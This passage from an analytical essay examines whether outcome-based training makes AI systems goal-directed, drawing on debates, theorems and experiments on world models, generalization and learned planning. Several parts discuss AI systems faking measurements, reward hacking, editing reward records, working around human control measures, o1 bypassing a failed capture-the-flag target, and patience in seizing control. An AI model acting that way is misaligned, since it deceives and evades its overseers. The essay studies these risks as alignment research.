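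Barnett and Gillen argue by induction that an AI that has overcome a hundred obstacles while pursuing a goal can probably overcome another of roughly the same class. A rocket project breaks down into many engineering problems of similar form, so an AI that handles a wide sample of them should handle the rest. But the argument depends heavily on what counts as the same class. In their own example, a walking robot recovers from a gentle poke but not from being knocked to the ground. They also write that the language models of early 2024 looked consequentialist close to their training data but often broke down when they met new obstacles.

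### Asking for one step at a time

Someone might accept that fixed routines fail but doubt that the AI itself has to steer. Greenblatt asked why people couldn't ask a question-answering system which action would be best at each point. The system would stop after each answer, and people would carry out the action, see what happened and ask again. He thought it unclear that such a system would want the long-run outcome, since it might only "want" to give a good response.

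The exchange goes back to an earlier discussion under the post *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*. The post suggests that if someone asked an "oracle", an AI that only answers questions, for a plan to do something very hard, the plan would probably involve agents acquiring power. An optimistic researcher would read the proposed plans and discard the dangerous ones. But according to the post, most conceivable plans do not work, so the researcher would have to read a great many to find a good one, and might not be able to tell which are dangerous.

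In a comment there, the source of his remark about biology experiments, Soares argued that the oracle could not write out a full plan at all. A plan with a branch for every possible result is a decision tree, which soon grows too large to write down. He also said that the right response to a surprising result is often to think about it and change one's understanding of the subject, and a complete plan would require doing that thinking in advance for every possible result. A reasoner compresses the tree by thinking only about the results that come up.

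*Looking at the A substitution, why doesn't this argument work?*, a comment in that discussion, tests the argument on a chess game against a grandmaster. The oracle can't list a reply to every sequence of moves, but it doesn't need to, because it can recommend opening with the queen's pawn, looking at the board, and then asking for another plan.

Soares had already included this possibility in his argument. In his view, an oracle asked to achieve something in a chaotic world can give only a few kinds of answer. It might find no plan, or run out of time and memory, and would then be useless. It might return a plan that includes running a reasoner in real time, and people would then have to make that reasoner safe. Or it might ask for observations and return one action at a time, each hard for a person to interpret. In that case, he thought, calling the system an "oracle" is falsely reassuring,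 and people need to make the oracle itself safe.

The decision-tree argument is strong against plans written out in advance, but weaker than the size of the tree suggests. If each of fifty steps may or may not bring an obstacle, there are $2^{50}$ possible histories, more than a quadrillion. But a list of remedies covers all of them if the right response depends only on the latest obstacle. The tree is unmanageable when the right response depends on the particular history, as in chess, where a good move in one position may lose in another. Even in chess, other participants noted, rules such as "capture toward the center" apply to very many positions, though they disagreed about how far a beginner could get with a book of such rules.

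The argument proves less against the ask-again proposal. A system that receives the latest observations and returns an action is a policy, so asking it fifty questions in a row produces an episode of fifty actions. The arithmetic applies to the whole loop, including the people asking the questions, and the loop has to re-route to succeed. The model's share of the steering depends on its training. If a judge rates each answer, as in Greenblatt's example of hourly ratings, people supply the direction. If the reward depends only on the result after the fiftieth answer, the training is outcome-based, whatever we call the system. In both cases people can change the question or decline to carry out an answer, which is an advantage as long as they understand the answers.

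### What is true by definition

Soares says the connection between long tasks and wanting seems to him "almost tautological", and part of it is a tautology. If a system achieves an outcome nearly every time, across widely varied starting conditions and obstacles, then by Soares's definition it wants that outcome, and no experiment could show otherwise.

Another part of the claim that could turn out false is that long tasks have varied obstacles. Printing the first billion prime numbers is a very long task, but a computer can do it by following a short fixed procedure. Length matters only because more time brings more surprises in tasks like founding a company or designing an experiment. A commenter on the post suggested using success at long tasks as a proxy for how strongly a system wants things, and noted that the proxy can fail because long tasks don't always bring varied contexts and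 complex obstacles.

The extension to obstacles of a different kind could also be false. According to the same commenter, people worry about control because an AI that can handle real-world obstacles in pursuit of a task can also handle the measures people have put in place to limit it. This is a claim about what the AI can do. To conclude that it would work around those measures, we also need to know that it would treat them as something to get past and not as part of the task.

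In his review, Byrnes took Soares's main point to be that when language models don't seem to try hard to reach long-term goals on their own, people worried about AI risk are relieved, while people who hope to build an AI that can run a company are disappointed. On this reading, progress in getting models to pursue such goals is bad news for the people worried about risk. Byrnes thought this was correct but not new, and he voted against including the post in a yearly selection of the best, partly because it was vague about what it was arguing against.

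Paul Christiano objected that the claim made no predictions. He asked for an example of a task that AI systems would be unable to do before they became "want-y", and he disputed that success at long tasks without wanting would be contradictory or even extremely surprising. One commenter suggested reliable trading on the AI's own behalf, but this doesn't help much because such trading already involves preferring some outcomes to others. A better test would take two models with the same success rate in training, one trained on varied obstacles and the other on obstacles that seldom varied, and block both in a way that neither had met. Soares's argument implies that the first should recover more often. If it didn't, that would be evidence against the empirical claim but not against the definition.

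### Steering toward an outcome while keeping to other standards

Even if all five premises are true, they establish only that the system pursues outcomes. Byrnes observed that a desire to act with integrity could still prevail. He also mentioned that developers might be able to build an AI's drive toward an outcome so that it doesn't make turning on them look attractive in new situations, though he was skeptical that this would be practical. Or people could choose not to build such systems and keep humans in the loop instead.

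Barnett and Gillen accept that a goal-directed system can have constraints on how it pursues its outcomes, but they question whether those constraints will hold. They call a constraint shallow if it is easy to specify but fails once a system searches for ways around it. A ban on explicitly false statements is shallow, because a system can mislead by choosing which true things to mention. A deeper constraint would concern effects, such as whether a conversation made someone's beliefs less true. Such a constraint is itself close to an outcome, so the same ability that gets a system past obstacles could also help it satisfy the constraint. Byrnes's kind of integrity would have to be like this, something the system steers toward in unfamiliar cases rather than a list of forbidden acts.

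A system can want both to finish a task and to act with integrity, but training may not preserve both wants. Suppose that in the fifty-step task, a quarter of the re-routing policy's recoveries involve a dishonest step, such as faking a measurement. A policy that refuses such steps recovers from 60% of obstacles instead of 80%, so it finishes 13% of the time instead of 36%. A reward that depends only on apparent success pushes training away from that policy. If only one recovery in eighty involves dishonesty, the honest policy finishes 35% of the time, and the pressure almost disappears. How long training leaves the weaker want intact depends on how often honesty makes success less likely and how often the reward detects dishonesty.

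Developers can add penalties, as Magma does for cheating. Cotra doubts that this would be enough, since penalties apply only to misconduct that raters notice. Under premise 1, training strengthens whatever scored well, which includes undetected misconduct. She expects that penalizing Alex for a failed attempt to seize control would teach it to be more patient. Her prediction assumes that the model already has some tendency to make such attempts and can tell when they would fail. It is therefore a reason to be careful about rewards, but not evidence that outcome-based training creates the tendency.

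### Evidence on what training finds and what carries over

Yudkowsky and Soares support the claim that training finds re-routing, and that it carries over, with a case involving OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason through problems. In a capture-the-flag exercise, a security test where the aim is to obtain a hidden piece of text, the target machine had failed to start, and the model found another way to get the text. They stress that OpenAI had trained o1 to solve puzzles in general, not to hack, and they conclude that "driven" behavior comes automatically.

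The case fits premise 5, since the model got past an obstacle that the designers of the exercise had not intended. But it is weak support for "automatically". We can't tell from one success how often the model gave up in similar situations. We also can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of pretraining, because people write a great deal about fixing broken computers, and a model that had learned to imitate them might have tried the same thing.

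Better evidence on whether training can produce re-routing comes from models that developers rewarded only for correct final answers, such as DeepSeek-R1-Zero, because abandoning a failed approach earned no reward of its own. Researchers can attribute the habit to reinforcement learning only after counting how often the pretrained model already did it. Game and robot agents trained on large families of tasks allow a cleaner test of whether re-routing carries over to new tasks and obstacles, since researchers can hold some back until training is over. Language-model agents trained on long tasks since 2024 are closest to the systems the argument is about, but developers seldom publish what the training tasks contained, so it is hard to say whether an obstacle was new.

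## How much behavior reveals about the mechanism inside

None of the selection argument's five premises mentions what happens inside the system. The argument holds regardless of the internal mechanism in the sense that outcome-based training, by definition, scores a model by its results, however the model gets them. It doesn't follow that the mechanism makes no difference to what the model will do later, which is a much stronger claim.

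### Selection by effects

The idea that results can shape something without regard to how it works is most familiar from biology. In *Selection by Consequences* (1981), the psychologist B. F. Skinner argued that natural selection is one example of a kind of causation that occurs only in living things and in machines that living things make. He thought the same kind of causation explained how individuals acquire habits and how cultures evolve. If a rat gets food after pressing a lever, it will press the lever more often, and an experimenter can predict this without knowing what made the rat press it the first time.

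The philosopher Elliott Sober distinguishes selection *for* a trait from selection *of* it. Sober (2008), in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, says there is selection for a trait if having it causes organisms to survive and reproduce better, and selection of a trait if organisms that have it do better on average, whatever the reason. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped our ancestors survive. Sober illustrated the distinction in 1984 with a toy, described in *From Toys to Games*, whose platforms have holes that get narrower toward the bottom. The toy sorts balls by size, although they also differ in color. Jerry Fodor, another philosopher, retold the example with round holes and marbles, where all the round marbles are red and all the square ones are some other color. Only red marbles fall through, but they do so because they are round, so there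 is selection of red marbles but selection for roundness.

Fodor objected that when two traits always occur together, there can be no fact about which one nature selected for, because nature has no intentions and, in his view, there are no laws about which traits are fitter. Sober replied that the trait selected for is the one that causes the outcome. The marbles fall through the holes because of their shape, since square ones don't fit and a round green one would have fallen through. The answer can be even clearer with a reward function, because we can often read the program. In Turner's mazes, where the goal is the only red object, the program might check only whether the agent has reached the goal's position. Color plays no part in the calculation, so there is selection for reaching the goal and only selection of heading toward red things. But this doesn't tell us what the agent learned.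 An agent that learned to head toward red things will still do so when the goal is blue.

In *On Multiple Realization and the Special Sciences*, Rosenberg (2001) described a further limit, which he called the blindness of selection to structure. A process that selects for effects, he argued, "cannot discriminate between differing structures with identical effects". His example is genes, which biologists could once say all consist of DNA. Then they discovered retroviruses, whose genes consist of RNA, and later prions, proteins that pass their folded shape to other proteins without using DNA or RNA. If selection depends only on passing on hereditary information, it doesn't favor one of these structures over another that does this equally well.

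Mechanisms with different structures can have the same effects until conditions change, and then the difference can matter a great deal to their success. The prions behind mad cow disease spread when farmers feed cattle the remains of infected animals. Once farmers stop, those prions lose their route, while the cows go on passing on their DNA.

Rosenberg thought that because selection doesn't distinguish between mechanisms with the same effects, a variety of mechanisms is overwhelmingly probable, though not certain. Evolution has had billions of years to find different solutions, and competitors keep changing the problem. A training run is much shorter and starts from a single network, so his reasons for expecting variety apply only in part. Training also gives the same reward to two networks that succeed equally often, but it may not be equally likely to produce them.

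### How gradient descent differs from a judge of results

Testing many finished models and keeping the one with the highest success rate would not favor either of two models that succeed equally often. Gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights step by step, instead starts with one network and changes each weight according to how strongly it affects the probability of the actions the model took. In the policy-gradient rule, the reward does not depend on the mechanism behind an action, but the gradient it multiplies does.

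A small extension of the retry example shows the consequence. Suppose that two signals inside the network feed into the retry logit $z$. One responds to a familiar error message, and the other responds to anything that blocks the task:

$$z = u\,x_{\text{error}} + v\,x_{\text{block}}.$$

Here $x_{\text{error}}$ and $x_{\text{block}}$ are the signal strengths, and $u$ and $v$ are weights that start at zero, so at first the model retries half the time. Both signals are present in every training task. The gradient of $z$ with respect to each weight is the strength of its signal, so every update changes the weights in proportion to those strengths.

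Suppose the error signal has strength 1 and the block signal 0.2. Once the model retries 90% of the time, $u$ has grown to 2.11 and $v$ to 0.42, and the error signal accounts for 96% of the logit. If the strengths are swapped, the trained model relies almost entirely on the block signal. The table compares the two models when they meet an unfamiliar obstacle, which triggers only the block signal.

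| Stronger signal at the start | Retries on training tasks | Retries at an unfamiliar obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar error message | 90% | 52% |
| Anything that blocks the task | 90% | 89% |

Someone judging only by results would rate these models the same. Training produced one or the other depending on what the network could already represent clearly.

The initial strength of a whole mechanism matters too. In a deep network, a signal usually passes through several layers of weights before it affects an action. As a simple model of two layers, suppose two equally helpful mechanisms each contribute the square of a single weight to the logit. The gradient for each weight is then proportional to the weight, so every update multiplies both weights by the same factor. If one mechanism starts out contributing a hundredth as much as the other, it will still do so at the end of training, and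 a mechanism whose weight starts at exactly zero will never develop.

Signals in real networks aren't so neatly separated, so these examples can't predict what any actual model learns. They do show that gradient descent tends to first reach mechanisms that are already strong or easy to build from what the network represents. A language model starts from whatever pretraining produced, which may include human habits of both persisting and stopping to ask.

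### Does training on reward make a model aim at reward?

A network that aimed at reward itself could score very well, but in *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner argues against assuming that training produces such a network. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it gets lots of reward and reliably chooses reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without reward. This definition is behavioral, like Soares's definition of wanting, because the agent need not represent reward explicitly or search for ways to get it. Turner thinks reward shapes a network's computations without necessarily becoming their goal, so he predicts that deep reinforcement learning agents will not come to value their reward signal "intrinsically and primarily".

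In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy gradient methods, such as REINFORCE and PPO, which have no built-in model for predicting consequences. The limit matters because engineers can also build an agent that predicts the reward of each possible plan and carries out the plan with the highest prediction, and such an agent aims at predicted reward by design. DeepSeek's method is a model-free policy gradient method, so it falls within the essay's scope.

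The update rule supports a weaker claim than Turner's prediction. It shows that reward can strengthen a network's behavior without the network aiming at reward, but not that no network will come to aim at it. If a language model can work out how a program or a person will grade its answer, then doing whatever would score well is a policy that succeeds on almost any task, and the rule would strengthen it like any other successful policy. Christiano expects that such a system would probably want reward, or a close correlate of it, because this kind of policy is so general. How likely that is depends partly on whether the network already has something close to this policy when training begins.

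Reward hacking doesn't settle the disagreement. A model that learns to recognize the test inputs and print the expected answers may be aiming at reward, aiming to pass the tests, or repeating a trick that happened to work. A better experiment, based on Turner's definition, would be to offer the model reward without task completion and see whether it takes the reward. Ordinary training seldom includes this experiment, because reward is supposed to arrive only when the model completes the task.

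### What competence requires a system to know

Competent enough behavior can establish something about what a system knows, even if it doesn't establish what the system aims for. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that any agent competent at a wide enough range of multi-step goals contains a predictive model of its environment. This model approximates the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. Researchers also use "world model" for other things, including video generators and simulators, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that a world model need only capture the properties that matter for its purpose.

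Their theorem makes four assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, the agent can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities never change.
- The agent observes the state completely, and always takes the same action when it has the same history and the same goal.
- A goal asks the agent to reach certain states or take certain actions, either now, at the next step or eventually. Goals can also be sequences of such sub-goals, or a choice between sequences. The depth $n$ is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence.
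- For every goal up to depth $n$, the agent succeeds at least $1-\delta$ times as often as the best possible agent would, where $\delta$ is its failure rate.

Under these assumptions, the agent's policy determines an estimate $\hat P$ of each true probability $P$, with an error of at most

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For an event with probability 0.3 and an agent with a 10% failure rate, the estimate's error is at most 0.068 at goal depth 101 and 0.022 at depth 1,001. For any failure rate below 100%, the estimate becomes as accurate as we like if the agent can handle deep enough goals. The assumptions don't concern the agent's architecture or training, so this result holds whatever the mechanism.

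The proof extracts the estimate by offering the agent choices. Suppose a robot can push a sticky door that opens on 30% of pushes and then shuts again. We give it a goal that it can meet in two ways. It can ring a bell and then have the door open on at most $k$ of its next ten pushes, or switch on a lamp and then have the door open on more than $k$. The bell and the lamp don't affect the door, so the robot's first action shows which result it treats as more likely. We then repeat this with different values of $k$.

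| $k$ | Chance of at most $k$ openings | Chance of more than $k$ openings | Better first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 85% | Lamp |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | Lamp |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | Bell |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | Bell |

A perfect robot switches from the lamp to the bell at $k=3$, which gives an estimate of 3 out of 10. A robot with a 10% failure rate has to switch at the same point, because choosing the worse option at $k=2$ or $k=3$ would reduce its chance of success by more than that rate allows. A robot with a 50% failure rate might switch anywhere from 2 to 4. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state gives the whole model.

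Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of this procedure on randomly generated environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals of every depth, which violates the fourth assumption. The average error still fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the agents learned to handle deeper goals, so the result may not require competence at every goal, at least in small environments.

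A second theorem covers myopic agents, which only have to reach the right state immediately after their first action. Such an agent can be perfect even if its policy reveals nothing about the probabilities. It needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not whether that action works 30% or 90% of the time. Like the selection argument, the argument for an internal model therefore requires goals that extend over several steps.

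### Extensions since 2025

The assumption that the agent never acts at random excludes most language models, because they sample their output. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops this assumption but requires a failure rate below 50%. The limit is needed because a robot that tosses a coin to choose between the bell and the lamp always does at least half as well as the best robot, yet we can't learn anything about the door from its choices.

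Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. We can offer the robot a choice between the door opening on the next push and the door staying shut on each of the next three pushes, instead of using goals that count openings. With a 30% door, the chances are 30% and 34%, so a perfect robot bets on the door staying shut. If the second option instead requires four failed pushes in a row, its chance falls to 24% and the robot bets on the door opening. From these two choices, we can infer that the door's probability of opening is between about 0.28 and 0.32. With goals like these, the error falls in proportion to $\log n/n$, faster than in the original theorem.

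His extension to agents that cannot fully observe their surroundings is harder to interpret. The theorem still holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. A blind robot could meet the goal by choosing the bell or the lamp and then moving at random, eventually pushing the door ten times without ever finding out whether it had succeeded. Only the choice between the bell and the lamp requires any knowledge. Cifuentes points out that this works because the goals concern the true state of the world and the robot has unlimited time. If the goals concerned only what the agent observes, it might not need to know the underlying world, and a penalty for delay might make the theorem false.

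*What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) shows that an agent that does nearly as well as possible on certain families of prediction tasks, even if only on average, must have a memory that distinguishes the situations those tasks distinguish. Suppose that a door opens on 90% of pushes if someone oiled it yesterday and on 10% otherwise, and that each case is equally common. An agent that remembers the oiling can bet correctly 90% of the time. An agent whose memory is the same in both cases must place the same bet in both, so it wins only half the time. If the chances were 55% and 45%, forgetting would lower the success rate by just five percentage points, so the requirement applies only where the distinction makes a large difference to the bet. This result limits the possible mechanisms more directly than a model reconstructed from outside does, though it doesn't show how the network stores the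 memory or what else the network uses it for.

### Why this constrains knowledge and not wanting

All of these theorems take the goal as an input. Richens and colleagues compare their result with two older problems. Planning uses a model of the world and a goal to find a policy. Inverse reinforcement learning uses a policy and a model of the world to infer the goal. Their theorem uses a policy and a goal to find the model of the world, so it assumes the goal, which is what someone worried about an AI's motives would want to know.

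In the door example, the robot even has to pursue opposite results on request, betting on few openings in one case and many in another. A system that would work toward only one fixed goal would fail the competence assumption. So the theorem best fits an agent like the one booking train tickets, which works toward whatever the user names. Such an agent must know a great deal about the world, but the theorem doesn't show what it would pursue if nobody gave it a goal.

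Richens and colleagues cite earlier work showing that an observer can fully determine an agent's reward function only by seeing its best policy in several environments. So although we can learn what an agent knows by varying its goals in one environment, we have to vary the environment to learn what it wants. A simple way to do this is to move the cheese in the mouse's corridor.

Richens and colleagues stress that their theorem proves only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan. The giant lookup table that copies a highly capable agent would pass the test just as well, because the test uses only choices. Any mechanism that produces these choices must carry the information in the world model, but it could do so in an explicit simulator or across a vast number of stored responses. Finding out whether trained networks actually plan requires experiments that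 look inside them.

### The same training behavior with different aims

Suppose three coding models behave identically in training, where only working code passes the tests and the reward always matches the test result. One aims at working code, one at passing the tests and one at a high recorded reward. Assuming each model always takes the easiest route to its aim, the table shows what it would do in two situations that training did not include.

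| Aim | The tests miss a bug | The model can edit the reward record |
|---|---|---|
| Working code | Fixes the bug | Writes working code |
| Passing the tests | Leaves the bug | Writes code that passes |
| A high recorded reward | Leaves the bug | Edits the record |

All three models steer toward an outcome, so the selection argument's conclusion is true of each, but only the one that edits the record is a reward optimizer in Turner's sense. A fourth model with a long list of remedies and no general aim could match them in training and then stop at an obstacle that wasn't on its list.

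Agents that meet the same standard of behavior can also differ in what they know. For an event with a probability of 1%, the error bound at depth 101 and a 10% failure rate is about 1.5 percentage points, so an agent could meet the standard while treating the event as impossible. Richens and colleagues also note that an agent can be able to pursue any goal in one environment without knowing which of two simultaneous changes causes the other. Suppose an agent can heat or vent a boiler whose gauge needle always moves with the pressure. It can do its job perfectly without knowing that the pressure moves the needle. If someone jams the needle, an agent that believes the needle moves the pressure might do the wrong thing.

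Skinner made a similar point about evolution in *A New Preface to Beyond Freedom and Dignity*, where he wrote that natural selection prepares an organism only for "a future that resembles the selecting past". He thought that learning within a lifetime partly corrected this, because new consequences could select new behavior. A model whose training has ended lacks that correction. *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes the states an agent aims at from the measure of success that shaped those aims, and observes that this measure stops shaping the aims once training ends, whereas people go on learning while they act. A deployed model with fixed weights can still respond to new information in its prompt, but a bad result no longer changes its aims.

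The selection argument is therefore independent of mechanism only through premise 4. Several mechanisms can succeed in training, and premise 5, that what training strengthens will also appear outside the training tasks, depends on which one a particular run produced. To predict that a model will get past an unfamiliar obstacle, or that it will treat a person trying to stop it as an obstacle, we need evidence about its mechanism or tests in which the possible mechanisms would lead to different behavior.

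## When varied tasks favor a general strategy over many special rules

The heuristics hypothesis is the main alternative to what the selection argument predicts. It holds that outcome-based training produces a large collection of rules, each of which persists because it helped on some tasks. Together the rules score well, but the model has no general aim. Whether we should expect such a collection or a general aim depends on the tasks and on what a network can learn most easily.

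### Tuning rules in advance or searching on the spot

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) examines when training would produce a network that searches for good actions by itself. It calls a system an optimizer if the system searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score highly on an objective represented inside it. This definition is narrower than robust steering because it requires a particular mechanism. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without searching for anything, so it is not an optimizer.

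The work of finding a good policy can be measured in bits, where each bit halves the set of candidate policies. Training can do this work in advance by tuning the network's rules, or it can build a network that does some of the work itself once it sees its situation. Training has to divide its tuning among every kind of situation, while the network can devote all of its own search to the one it is in.

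Suppose there are $N$ kinds of situation, each needing a completely different policy. Training supplies $P$ bits in total, and building a network that can do $x$ bits of searching uses up $f(x)$ of them. The total for each situation is greatest at

$$x^* = \arg\max_x\;\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $f'(x)=N$, so it is best to improve the network's search until one more bit of searching would take $N$ bits of training. For example, if $P$ is 10,000 and $f(x)$ is $x^2$, the network can search with at most 100 bits.

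| Kinds of situation | Bits per situation, tuned rules only | Best amount of searching | Bits per situation, best mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 5 | 1,002.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 125 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 100 | 100 |

Search adds almost nothing when there are ten kinds of situation, but when there are a thousand, a network that relies on tuned rules has a tenth as many bits as one that searches.

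Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model. Its most important assumption is that each situation needs a completely different policy. They admit that $N$ is vague, because we can divide the same environment into more or fewer situations. They also assume that building a searching network is equally hard however varied the environment is.

Their other argument is about compression. The list of turns that solves one long maze is longer than a program that solves any maze. If training favors policies with short descriptions, it might produce a general maze-solver even if it used only one maze.

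They also list pressures against search. Gradient descent changes a network gradually, and half of a search algorithm may be no better than none, so training may never reach the complete version. A penalty on running time favors rules prepared in advance. However, a network that can store intermediate results has more time to search, which is one reason to expect more searching from a language model that writes out its reasoning than from one that must answer immediately. A model that has learned to predict people may also already contain some mechanisms for pursuing goals, since people pursue goals.

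### Twenty yes-or-no features

Barnett and Gillen make a similar argument about the amount of computation needed. Working out how to get past an obstacle takes computation, whether it happens during training or when the obstacle appears. Suppose 20 independent yes-or-no features describe an obstacle to a software agent, such as whether it has permission to write files and whether the network is down. That gives $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, possible cases. If each needs its own response, preparing them all during training takes over a million computations, while an agent that works out its response when it meets an obstacle needs only one per obstacle. A thousand training cases would cover less than 0.1% of the possibilities.

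Working out responses as obstacles arise takes less computation than preparing them all in advance only if the agent meets fewer obstacles than there are possible cases. A popular model might meet a billion obstacles. It would then work out each response about 950 times on average, so storing the responses would take less computation. With 40 features, there would be over a trillion cases, and working out responses as needed would take less.

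Barnett and Gillen also argue that stored responses fail when an entirely new class of obstacle appears, whereas a system that stores a target outcome can try to compute a new response. This is a reason to want such a system, but training doesn't reward a model for what it would do on obstacles it never meets. If a training run repeats the same thousand cases, a model can score perfectly by memorizing a thousand responses, even if it would fail on a million others. Training rewards generality only if new cases keep appearing. If each of a thousand episodes draws its case at random from a million, fewer than one pair of episodes will match on average, so a response stored for one exact case will almost never be useful again.

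By this standard, 20 features is not many for a modern training run. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts would cover each of the million cases about five times, but with 40 features they would cover less than 0.001% of the cases.

### When cheap rules are enough

The million cases are a problem only if they have little in common. If the right response depends on three of the 20 features, eight rules cover every case, and a thousand training cases provide about 125 examples of each rule.

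Some obstacles may also be much more common than others. Suppose that each feature marks something going wrong, and each goes wrong 5% of the time. Then 92% of the situations that arise involve at most two problems, and there are only 211 such cases. A few thousand training episodes would include nearly all of them. In the earlier fifty-step calculation, a list of remedies covering nine-tenths of obstacles did two-thirds as well as a general ability to re-route. So training may only weakly favor a general strategy, even when the number of possible cases is enormous.

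At the other extreme is a lock that opens only when an even number of its 20 switches are up. Any rule that looks at only 19 of them is right half the time, which is no better than guessing. Counting the switches that are up handles every case, but it involves no search and no pursuit of a goal. Variety can therefore favor a general method without favoring a goal-directed one. A general method is most likely to be goal-directed when the best response depends on what will happen several steps later.

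### How many game levels agents needed

In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues at OpenAI measured how much variety it takes to get past memorization. They built a video game called CoinRun, in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is for collecting the coin. A program generates the levels, so the researchers could train agents on any number of them and then test the agents on levels they had never seen. Each agent trained for 256 million time steps. The table gives the percentage of levels completed, averaged over five runs.

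| Levels in training | Training levels | New levels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4% | 66.6% |
| 500 | 99.2% | 80.3% |
| 1,000 | 97.7% | 84.8% |
| 4,000 | 97.7% | 95.9% |
| 16,000 | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| Unlimited | 98.1% | 98.3% |

Training scores alone show almost no difference between these agents. When there were few levels, the reward didn't favor the general agents, because the others already completed nearly every level.

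The amount of variety needed differed with the game and the network. In a game of random mazes, agents trained on 1,000 levels solved 68% of new mazes, and agents did as well on new mazes as on training mazes only after training on about 128,000 levels. In CoinRun, a smaller network trained on 4,000 levels completed 78% of new levels, while the network in the table completed 96% after training on the same number.

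Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, extended the work to 16 games, called Procgen. Agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap. In another experiment, agents always played the levels in the same order and became competent at the first several in most games. When the researchers shuffled the order, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the games in general.

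In many of the games, once the training set had enough levels, adding more also improved scores on the training levels. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a large set of levels acts as a curriculum, because its easy levels teach skills that are useful on the hard ones. This supports the selection argument's fourth premise, that training can find re-routing, since variety may help a network discover general skills as well as penalize it for lacking them.

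But these experiments can't show whether the agents planned. An agent with good reflexes for jumping over obstacles might complete nearly all of the new levels, which come from the same generator as the old ones. To distinguish reflexes from planning, researchers have to look inside the networks.

### Rules for arithmetic and Othello

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models answer problems such as "226 − 68 =" without writing out any steps. Their main example was Llama3-8B, a model from Meta that treats each whole number up to 1,000 as one token. About 500,000 additions of two such numbers have a sum of at most 1,000. A model could memorize the answers, learn an algorithm like the one children use, or do something in between.

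To find the relevant parts of the network, they ran it on one problem while replacing the activity of a single component with its activity on another problem, and measured how much the answer changed. The components they identified accounted for 96% of the model's performance on arithmetic. Within those, about 200 neurons in each of 16 layers were enough to get the right answers. (A neuron here is one unit of the network, with a level of activity that depends on the input.)

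Many of these neurons responded to a simple pattern. One was active on subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and raised the probability of every answer in that range. Others responded to patterns such as an even first number. No single rule gives the answer, but several together can. If one rule favors results from 150 to 180 and another favors numbers ending in 8, only 158, 168 and 178 fit both.

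An automatic procedure classified 91% of the important neurons as following such rules. Switching off all the neurons for one type of rule lowered accuracy on the problems it applied to by an average of 29 points, from 95%, and had less effect on other problems. In Pythia-6.9B, a model whose developers published copies from different stages of training, the same kind of mechanism already accounted for most of the model's performance on these problems at the earliest stage that Nikankin and colleagues examined. They found no sign that the rules had replaced an earlier algorithm or that a later one replaced the rules.

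A few thousand neurons with overlapping rules handle half a million additions, though not perfectly, which is strong evidence that a large number of cases doesn't force a network to learn a general algorithm. However, Nikankin and colleagues chose the categories of rule themselves, and they suggest that a model that reads numbers one digit at a time might work differently. The models they studied also learned arithmetic as a by-product of predicting text, with no reward for correct answers. More recent work, including *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026), builds on this by examining whether the same neurons handle arithmetic written in symbols, words and code.

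Nikankin and colleagues also cite *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), by Adam Karvonen, Can Rager and two others. It reports that a network trained on the board game Othello uses many separate rules to predict legal moves. This is less surprising than the arithmetic result, because whether a move is legal depends only on the current board, so the network doesn't need to look ahead.

### A plan inside a Sokoban network

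In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them, so pushing one into a corner can make a level impossible. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a network on 900,000 small levels with four boxes each. The reward was +10 for finishing a level, +1 for each box pushed onto a target, −1 for each box pushed off one and −0.1 for every step. This is close to outcome-based training, though the rewards for individual boxes also guide the network along the way. The network has only 1.29 million weights, about 1.4 for each training level, so it has little room to store a solution for each.

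Nobody built a planner into the network. To look for one, the researchers trained simple linear models, called probes, to predict from the network's internal activity which way each box would move next from each square. The predictions were over 90% accurate up to 50 steps ahead.

A probe might pick up information that the network doesn't use, so the researchers also edited the internal activity to make the probe predict a different direction. The box then moved in the new direction 49% of the time. Some failures were cases where the new direction would have got a box stuck. When they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked without an obvious dead end, the figure rose to 83%. In most cases where they pushed the network into a worse plan and then stopped interfering, it formed a better plan and followed it, even though training had never included such a disturbance.

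The network also learned to use extra time. Giving it six free steps at the start of a level, when it could compute but not move, raised its success rate by 4.7%. Without them, it sometimes walked in circles before making a push it couldn't undo, and its plan changed 60% faster while circling than at other times. Every step reduced its reward, but circling makes sense if a wrong push can forfeit the +10.

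Taufeeque and colleagues distinguish having a plan from searching, which means generating several plans, evaluating them and choosing the best. They found no evidence that the network assigned values to competing plans, but say they have low confidence that it doesn't search. The network may instead use learned rules to improve a single plan. If so, it can have both a general strategy and a collection of heuristics, because the rules can operate on a plan rather than directly on actions.

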